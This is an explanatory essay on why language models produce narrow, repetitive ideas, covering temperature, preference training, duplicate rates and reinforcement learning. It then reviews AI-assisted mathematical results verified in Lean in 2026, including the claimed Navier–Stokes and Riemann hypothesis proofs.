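A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares each one and rescales them to add up to 1, so the three words get 78%, 20% and 2%. A temperature of 2 takes square roots instead, which gives 47%, 33% and 19%.

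Raising the temperature to get unusual ideas makes the word probabilities more even at every draw, including the many where only one word makes sense. If each word had a 1% chance of being wrong, a 500-word research proposal would have less than a 1% chance of containing no wrong words. Many systems therefore also use a cutoff called top-p, which keeps only the most probable words until their probabilities add up to a set total. In the example above, a total of 0.9 would exclude "glacier".

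### Why training narrows the range

A base model is trained only to predict text, and its training data contains many ways to continue almost any sentence. Developers then train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and often to produce answers that human raters prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that training on raters' preferences narrows the range of answers because raters like familiar text.

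They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers whose raters had judged both answers equally correct. The answer that a base model found more probable tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. If training rewards this preference, then among equally good answers the trained model's probabilities become

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the base model's probability for answer $y$, $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' preference for familiar text, and $\beta$ is how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1. With a $\gamma$ of 2, the metaphors in the example would again get 78%, 20% and 2%, so the training has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.5. It acts on whole answers, however, so raising the temperature word by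 word doesn't neatly reverse it.

Some of the measured $\alpha$ may reflect real quality that the correctness ratings did not measure, because clear writing is probably both more predictable and more helpful.

Preference training is also only part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems by Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. They defined diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors of poems written for the same prompt. The base model scored 45.4%. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 20.8%, and preference training cut it further to 10.8%. Raters' tastes can't explain the first, larger drop, because supervised fine-tuning uses example answers instead of ratings. The base model's score may be inflated, though, because off-topic poems also count as diverse.

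### What duplicates cost

If each distinct idea has a chance $p$ of being a breakthrough, the chance of at least one breakthrough among $n$ distinct ideas is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose the probability $p$ that a distinct idea is a breakthrough is 1 in 10,000. A model that produces 10,000 ideas, all distinct, has a 63% chance of at least one breakthrough. If half are distinct, the chance is 39%. If 5% are distinct, the model has effectively made 500 attempts, and the chance is about 5%.

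The figure of 5% comes from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), which used an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. The agent proposed 4,000 ideas on each of several topics in language-model research, such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. Each prompt included ten papers picked at random from a relevant set, the titles of all the ideas so far, and an instruction to avoid repeating those ideas. Software turned each idea into a vector and marked it as a duplicate if its cosine similarity with any earlier idea was above 0.8. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas remained after duplicates were removed.

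The agent also produced fewer new ideas in each batch than in the last, and the total levelled off. If each distinct idea has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a breakthrough, 200 of them give a 2% chance of at least one, and running the agent for longer on the same topic would barely raise that chance. Reaching 10,000 distinct ideas would take fifty such topics.

But the count of 200 could be much too low, because the software compared each idea with thousands of others. Suppose that all 4,000 ideas were different and that one pair in 200 nevertheless scored above 0.8 by accident. If such accidents were independent, the expected number of survivors would be

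$$\sum_{i=0}^{3999}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{200}\right)^i \approx 200$$

which matches the reported result, and the total would level off in the same way. Real matches cluster together, so this is only a rough guide, and the researchers did inspect pairs by hand before choosing the threshold. Still, accidental matches can be common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt scored above 0.8. They used a different program to produce the vectors and everyday prompts instead of research topics, so their rate doesn't carry over directly.

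The 5% figure is best treated as a historical example of how much duplicates can reduce the number of distinct ideas. Later studies don't update the figure because they mostly measure how similar models' answers are, without counting distinct ideas.

Even 200 distinct proposals are a lot by human standards. The 49 researchers who wrote ideas for the same study spent an average of 5.5 hours on each, so 200 ideas would take one person about 1,100 hours, or more than half a working year. A model from 2024 could already write more distinct short proposals than any individual.

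Those proposals may not be worth as much as a leading scientist's attempts. Simonton's equal-odds rule describes people who learn from one project before starting the next, whereas all 4,000 samples come from the same fixed network. The calculation also gives every distinct idea the same chance of success. A model's most probable ideas are likely to be ones people have already published, which cannot be historically new. If breakthroughs are more common among improbable ideas, narrowing the range of ideas reduces the chance of a breakthrough by more than the duplicate count suggests.

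### How similar models' answers are

The best-known evidence that models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, a dataset they called Infinity-Chat. They gave 100 of the requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers per request from each model, and compared the answers' vectors. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a single model's answers to the same request was above 0.8.

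Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Qwen, Alibaba's model, wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. The main test used a top-p of 0.9, which removes the least probable words at every step, so it would have understated how varied the models can be. But in a second test, with a temperature of 2 and a different cutoff, 61% of pairs of answers still had similarities above 0.8.

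The sameness is real but much smaller than these numbers first suggest. Answers to unrelated requests have a typical similarity of about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be much more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues propose comparing Jiang and colleagues' pairs with pairs of answers that have the same prompt but different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Such pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Jiang and colleagues' pairs still exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as these do.

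Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each answer compared time to, a method that doesn't use vectors. Among 750 answers from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% compared time to a river. In Jiang and colleagues' own data, the share was 90.2%. The other comparisons included a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and many that appeared only a few times. The models can therefore produce rare ideas, but someone who asks for one answer at a time will mostly get rivers. Most of the rare comparisons came from answers that listed several metaphors rather than one.

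People might well say "river" too, since the metaphor goes back at least to Heraclitus. Neither study has a human comparison group. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to recruit one online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Standard creativity tests provide better human comparisons. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies, including the two large DAT comparisons in the previous section, in which models matched or beat people on average creativity but gave much less varied answers as a group. A model can therefore outscore most people on an individual answer and still produce a narrower range of ideas than a group of those people would.

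The same thing can happen when people use AI. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, which Patel and colleagues summarize, some writers could see AI-generated ideas before writing a short story. Readers judged their stories more creative and better written than those of people who worked alone, but the stories were also more alike. Progress in a field depends more on variety across the group than on individual gains like these.

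Patel and colleagues then looked at whether models have grown more alike over time. They tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, on the Alternate Uses Task and 100 Infinity-Chat requests. For models $i$ and $j$ and prompt $p$, the distance between their answers is

$$d_{ij,p} = 1 - \cos(x_{i,p}, x_{j,p})$$

where $x$ is the vector of an answer. They averaged this over all the prompts, compared only models from different providers, and grouped the models into nine successive release periods.

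On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On Infinity-Chat it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To keep providers with many models from dominating the results, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider in each period. The distance fell every time on both sets of prompts.

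The direction of the change is therefore fairly certain, but its meaning is less clear. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the study can't show whether individual models have become more repetitive. On the Alternate Uses Task, one vector represented a model's whole list of uses for an object. Two lists could move closer because newer models write longer answers or share a format, even if the lists contain as many different ideas as before. Patel and colleagues leave tests of answer length and structure to future work. The change was small on Infinity-Chat, which covers a much wider range of tasks, and this is a reason to doubt that the larger fall shows a general collapse in variety.

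### Whether reinforcement learning extends a model's reach

Reinforcement learning has produced much of the recent improvement in mathematics and programming, where a checker can mark answers automatically. Researchers disagree about whether it enables a model to find solutions that were previously out of reach or only makes it find the same solutions more often. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

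$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

This is the same formula as for breakthroughs. In practice researchers don't know $p$, so they draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate pass@k as $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. The fraction is the chance that $k$ of those answers, chosen at random, are all wrong.

A model can improve at $k$ = 1 and get worse at large $k$. For example, a model might solve one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time before reinforcement learning. If it then solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second, its average on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, however, the original model averages 96% and the trained one 50%.

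*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models solved more problems when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k$ = 128. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

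To check whether the base models were just guessing the final answers, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on 25 easy-to-state problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as random as the base model's. It still solved fewer problems at large $k$, so overly cautious sampling doesn't fully explain its narrower range.

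*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that this happens because the training reinforces successful attempts, so the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. But those are the problems it must learn to solve to become more capable. The paper argues that a curriculum, a deliberate ordering of the training problems, can get around this. In principle, practice on easier problems could raise the success rate on a harder one from practically zero to one in a few hundred, and ordinary reinforcement learning would then have some successes to reinforce.

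*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) partly supports both sides. It examined 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the benefit of short training came from better-formatted answers, but longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

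The dispute is partly about how probable a solution must be to count as one the model can already produce. A language model gives almost every possible text a probability above zero, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random words would eventually contain a correct solution. If a solution has a probability of one in a million, 1,024 attempts have only a 0.1% chance of finding it, so a test of that size can hardly distinguish it from an impossible one. Training that raised this probability to one in a hundred would make an existing solution likelier, but for anyone limited to a small number of attempts, the solution would be new in practice.

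Yue and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that some common forms of reinforcement learning narrow the range of problems that small open models can solve, but it doesn't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning, clearly expands the range of problems it can solve. This helps weaker models catch up, but the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from.

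### Ways to get more variety

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues told models to write five answers and give a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. When they asked for a story that began "Without a goodbye," the usual prompt produced three stories about a woman named Elara vanishing from her side of the bed. With the new prompt, one story was about a friend's farewell email, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapsed in the middle of a song.

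Across creative writing tasks, the method raised diversity by 1.6 to 2.1 times. Human raters, who scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), also found more diversity. Their scores rose from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems, from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes. Asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93, but the same kind of request helped much less with poems and stories.

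Asking for a plain list can also work better than verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested both on simple questions with many known answers. When allowed up to 100 answers, GPT-4o gave 92.8% of the known ones when simply asked to list them all and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the two methods were about equal, at 92.4% and 93.8%. Most of the benefit in these tests seems to come from generating the answers together, with the earlier ones in context. But recalling known answers is far easier than inventing new ones, and the 2024 research agent repeated itself even with its earlier titles in context.

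Rewording a prompt can vary the phrasing of the answers much more than their ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. The poet prompt nearly tripled one measure of how many dimensions the vectors representing the answers spread across, from 43.7 to 120.2. Among answers whose idea could be identified, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would be just as varied) rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be due to chance. More varied phrasing does little to make a breakthrough more likely, because that depends on the number of different ideas.

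Varying the starting material is a more promising remedy in theory, because a model that reads different papers has different things to combine. But the 2024 research agent read ten random papers each time and still produced only 200 ideas that passed its duplicate check. The experiment had no version in which the papers stayed the same, so how much the variation helped is unknown.

Other researchers try to keep a model's ideas varied during training. According to *PRISM* (2026), narrow sampling makes reinforcement learning stall because the model gets feedback on many versions of the same solution. *PRISM* gives the model a controllable source of variation and reports that this preserves diversity during training in mathematics and programming. If that holds for larger models, it would address both the repetition and the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found.

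A population of agents could also help, as long as its members differ. Suppose ten agents each produce 500 distinct ideas, and each idea again has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a breakthrough. If none of their ideas overlap, the population has a 39% chance of at least one breakthrough. If they all produce the same 500, the chance is 5%, the same as for a single agent.

Answers from different companies' models overlap heavily, though not completely. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to each request from 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about eight models on average. If the models had nothing in common, all 50 would have come from one model. If they were interchangeable, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate, the 50 would have come from about 22. Using a second or third model therefore adds variety, though perhaps less each year if the trend Patel and colleagues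 found continues.

Giving copies of one model different names or roles probably adds less variety, since the copies all learned from the same text. Human newcomers to a field, like the outsiders who moved in after a star scientist's death, have an advantage because they draw on different earlier work.

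## Solving hard problems that people have already posed

Thousands of different ideas are of little use if someone has to read them all to find the good one. A checker, a procedure that automatically decides whether a proposed answer is right or how good it is, makes this unnecessary. Many open problems in mathematics have exact statements, so software can test proposed solutions, and a model can succeed even if almost all its attempts are wrong. In 2026, mathematicians and AI companies took advantage of this to settle problems that the best people in their fields had failed to solve for decades.

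### Propose, test, keep the best

In this method, a language model proposes an answer, often as a computer program. A checker runs the program and scores the result. Other software keeps the highest-scoring programs and puts a few of them into the model's next prompt, with a request to improve on them. The process repeats, sometimes millions of times.

Keeping the best answers matters more than the number of attempts. Suppose a solution requires five improvements, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the next one. A model that can keep each improvement needs about 5,000 attempts on average, while one that has to make all five at once needs about 10¹⁵. Keeping improvements only works if the checker can detect partial progress.

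FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, was an early success. It worked on the cap set problem, which is to pick as many points as possible from a grid without any three forming a line. The grid has three positions along each dimension, and lines can wrap around its edges. In eight dimensions, the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points, which is too many to try every possible selection. FunSearch's model wrote short programs that gave every point a priority. A fixed routine went through the points in that order and kept each one that didn't complete a line. Each program's score was the number of points kept. The best program scored 512, while the largest set found before had 496 points.

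AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same loop to longer programs. Its best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of numbers, or matrices. The textbook method takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

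AlphaEvolve found a scheme for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. People supplied the problem, the checker and a working program that searched for multiplication schemes. The model repeatedly rewrote that program, and versions that found schemes with fewer multiplications scored higher. A scheme is easy to check by expanding its formulas and seeing whether they give the right product.

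The saving compounds because the entries can themselves be matrices. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes five levels of recursion, so the new scheme needs 48⁵ (about 255 million) multiplications. That is about 10% fewer than Strassen's, which needs 49⁵ (about 282 million). The gain is modest, but nobody had improved on Strassen's scheme for this kind of matrix in 56 years.

### What Lean certifies

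A proof is harder to score than a set of points, because the checker has to follow an argument. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write a proof so that software verifies every step. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates Lean's introduction to 2013. A small piece of code called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

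Mathematicians break long proofs into smaller statements, called lemmas. Lean can check each lemma separately, so a model can get a sign of partial progress before it has a whole proof. A group of agents can keep all the lemmas it proves and build on them, much as FunSearch kept its best programs. Choosing lemmas that lead to the theorem remains difficult, and Lean doesn't help with that.

According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wants people to ask four questions about any AI-written Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

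Software can largely answer the last three questions. A tool called comparator, for example, checks the proved theorem against a trusted statement to make sure that nobody has altered a definition. An altered definition can make a hard theorem trivial. If a file redefined a function so that it was never zero, any claim about where its zeros lie would be true. A person who knows the field still has to check that the formal statement matches the informal problem, but they need to read only the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

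A Lean certificate also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. A model that translates the paper into Lean might replace a faulty argument with a sound one, so the theorem would be true even though the paper's proof was wrong.

### From May to August

On May 20, 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns the maximum number of pairs among $n$ points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives $n-1$ pairs, and a suitable square grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that for every fixed $\delta$ above zero, the maximum is below $n^{1+\delta}$ once $n$ is large enough. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the model found an infinite family of arrangements with $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for a fixed $\delta$ above zero, and the mathematician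 Will Sawin later showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

An exponent of 0.014 makes little difference for any realistic number of points, since $n^{0.014}$ doesn't reach 2 until $n$ is about 3 × 10²¹. But the conjecture ruled out any positive exponent. People checked this proof by reading it. OpenAI sent it privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion paper. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the proof marks the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem.

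A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture followed in July. The conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has an inverse that also consists of polynomials. Counterexamples suit a propose-and-check loop very well because anyone with algebra software can compute the determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output, which means the map has no inverse.

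In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new result in related mathematics in the process. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work, and Claude and another employee wrote a Lean version. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier, a reasonable judgment that was out of date within three months.

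### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

where $u$ is the velocity, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity and $f$ an outside force. The open question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or blowup. No real fluid can do this, so a blowup would show that the equations stop describing fluids under some conditions.

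In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem. The institute's description of it has four statements, and proving any one of them would solve the problem. According to statements A and B, a fluid's motion always stays smooth if no outside force acts on it. Statements C and D allow a smooth outside force, and according to them the motion can stop being smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, announced a proof of C and D.

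Allowing a force does not make the problem trivial. Anyone can choose a velocity that blows up and work out the force that would produce it, but that force usually blows up too. For example, the function $u = 1/(1-t)$ becomes infinite at $t = 1$. In the equation $du/dt = -u + f$, the required force is $1/(1-t)^2 + 1/(1-t)$, which also becomes infinite. But if the equation is $du/dt = u^2 + f$, then $du/dt$ and $u^2$ both equal $1/(1-t)^2$, so no force is needed.

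OpenAI's proof achieves a similar cancellation for a fluid. The fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward, getting longer and thinner. The terms for acceleration, pressure, viscosity and the fluid's transport of its own momentum all become enormous but nearly cancel, and the force that makes up the difference stays smooth.

OpenAI's staff made several of the strategic choices. On September 1 they heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. For the Navier-Stokes problem, they gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. They also posed easier problems, including blowup in the Euler equations, which are the Navier-Stokes equations with zero viscosity. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved the version of the Euler problem with no outside force.

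Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights and pass them between groups. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens. Writing and verifying the Lean version took another 17 hours.

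Sébastien Bubeck, who led the effort, put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports a company estimate that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. The lower figure is presumably OpenAI's own computing cost.

The central idea in OpenAI's proof came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, on whose work the proof relied heavily, according to Quanta Magazine. They build a blowup from an infinite sequence of layers, each of which is a well-behaved flow. Tao (2026), a Fields medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains that each new layer is a small, localized ripple. The larger flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until it dominates, at which point the next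 ripple repeats the process on a smaller scale. By 2023 the pair had shown that this makes a version of the Euler equations blow up, but the force they needed was not smooth, and the remaining step was to smooth it.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had taken that step for the Euler equations a few weeks before OpenAI began. They worked in a personal capacity and used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026) reports that they made slow progress for about a year, then obtained the result on August 15. They verified it in Lean a week later. They announced it about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own result, and OpenAI acknowledges that their result for the Euler equations with a force came first.

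Buckmaster has asked whether OpenAI's models learned from the drafts that he and Alpöge put into Codex. He also alleges that Bubeck pressed him to drop Alpöge as a coauthor because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* reports that Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory." OpenAI says it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem but cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

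The dispute affects how much credit the agents deserve for finding their approach themselves. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, Buckmaster said that "almost nobody" else was working on the route through a smooth force. OpenAI gave all four statements to different groups, which offers an innocent explanation for why its agents tried that route. But even by OpenAI's account, the company started because of a rumor that such problems had become solvable. The rumor was useful in deciding whether to spend millions of dollars, and Buckmaster and Alpöge did not have it.

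Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed, in a paper of October 6, that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. The theorem still holds if the Lean statement is right, because the Lean proof does not depend on the written one. But the Lean proof is then not evidence that the written argument is correct, so mathematicians have to check that argument in the ordinary way before they build on it.

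### The October release

On October 6, OpenAI published a large set of results from the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Published counts differ. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, reports 722 manuscripts, and Head Topics' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI-Solved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also reports 722 papers. Understanding AI reports 706 significant results, and Quanta Magazine, as Torres cites it, reports 377 results.

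The figures of 722 manuscripts and 377 results are compatible if each result takes nearly two manuscripts on average. The figure of 706 is so close to 722 that it probably also counts manuscripts, perhaps after some withdrawals, rather than separate results. The figure of 377 is therefore safer for judging the model's output.

Quanta Magazine also reports that most of these results came from a single prompt. This makes the October release the best evidence that a model can solve open problems without an expert steering it, but the checking was far from complete. The Next Web reported at the time that OpenAI had warned of possible errors in the results without Lean proofs. According to Buzzard, nobody had run the strictest tests on many of the Lean proofs by November 12. Head Topics reports that some of the papers have since been retracted because of mistakes, so the number of papers may overstate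 the number of theorems proved.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for $s$ greater than 1 is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to complex values of $s$. The hypothesis is that, apart from the negative even integers, the function equals zero only where the real part of $s$ is 1/2. The locations of these zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur. For instance, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for their number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

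On November 20, Alpöge released a proof he had developed with an internal version of Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code and also covered the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. He had worked on it for about six weeks, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

His starting point was a method that the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, which proves a counterpart of the hypothesis in a simpler setting. Consider the equation $y^2 = f(x)$, where $f$ is a polynomial and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime. To limit how many values of $x$ have a solution, Stepanov constructed another polynomial that is zero at every one of them. It is also zero many times over, in the sense that $(x-3)^2$ is zero twice at $x = 3$. A polynomial of degree $D$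 has at most $D$ zeros, counting repeats. If $N$ values of $x$ have a solution and the polynomial is zero $m$ times at each, then

$$mN \le D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \le \frac{D}{m}$$

With a degree of 5,200 and 100 repeats, for example, at most 52 values of $x$ can have a solution. The repeats make the limit tight, and we can detect them by differentiating the polynomial. Ordinary whole numbers have no derivative, so Stepanov's argument doesn't carry over to the original hypothesis.

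Alpöge's letter, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how he and Claude got around this. Alpöge thought of combining two quite different ideas that both appeared in a simplified problem, then directed the work to the corresponding situation for the real one. This led to a chain of theta lifts, which are transformations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift takes the place of one of Stepanov's repeats.

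Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, proposing about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts to count primes up to $X$, or 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge says that this was one of tens of such steps and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with finding the chain, but he writes in his letter only that the simplified problem "led us" to it, so it is unclear who first suggested it.

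So it was mainly Alpöge who chose the approach, while Claude did much of the hardest technical work. Alpöge says in a footnote that he isn't yet an expert in Claude's parts and that his description of them "might make zero sense." This is all based on his own account, and he works for Anthropic, but he has little reason to understate his role in such a famous proof.

The approach also draws on work by OpenAI. Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method, and ends on November 16 with the generalized hypothesis. So an idea from OpenAI's model seems to have helped a mathematician and another company's model within six weeks.

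On November 21, the Lean community certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct" (quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The formal statement came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. It was written more than a year before the proof, for a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), so Alpöge couldn't have adjusted it to suit his argument. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched it.

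Several kernels then checked the proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. The reviewers ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original contained malicious code. ENTER.CO reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled all 175,187 modules without error and found that the main theorems relied only on the three standard axioms. An independent rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file exactly.

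The certificate applies to the original hypothesis. Support for the generalized one comes from later checks. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude's help, released two shorter versions of the proof that cover both, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. One has about 300,000 lines and the other about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the shorter one the next day and found no errors. (Many news stories said the written proof would fill 250,000 pages. Alpöge later said that this was a joke, and apologized.)

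Only an extraordinary coincidence of errors could mean that the Riemann hypothesis is still unproved, although mathematicians are still working out what the proof explains. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for its prize require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge.

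### Navier–Stokes without a force

Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced on November 20 that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. Many mathematicians regard the unforced case as the real problem, according to *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026). Their result is stronger than OpenAI's because it doesn't rely on choosing a convenient force.

Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof follows one of the paths experts had expected. A computer first constructs an approximate solution that repeats itself on smaller and smaller scales as the blowup approaches. Rigorous estimates then show that an exact solution exists close to it.

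The same idea proves that 2 has a square root. Squaring 1.4142 gives slightly less than 2 and squaring 1.4143 gives slightly more, so an exact root lies between them. For a fluid, the approximate solution is a complicated flow, and the proof needs a large numerical calculation to show that the approximation's errors are small enough.

That calculation is the weak point so far. There is a 79-page paper and a Lean formalization, but in late November Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that the numerical certificate the proof depends on had not been released. Outsiders can't check the whole argument until it is, so the result is less secure than the Riemann proof.

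A third announcement that day concerned the Euler equations without a force, a case OpenAI's agents had already solved in September. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with a lot of help from AI, wrote a proof that Tao describes as human-readable, and they also formalized it in Lean.

### How often the systems fail

These successes are little evidence of how often AI systems fail, because a company can choose which of its results to announce. Epoch AI chose the open problems in its FrontierMath Erdős set in advance, and AI systems working under a fixed budget solved 2 of the 68 (about 3%). With so few successes, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 10%.

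The October release has no comparable success rate, because its 377 successes could have come from 400 attempts or from 40,000. Tao has complained that AI companies rarely disclose failed approaches, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. OpenAI did say that its September effort had started on all six open Millennium problems. It solved one, but that result isn't a fair estimate of the model's ability on the other five, because OpenAI took agents off them after a few days.

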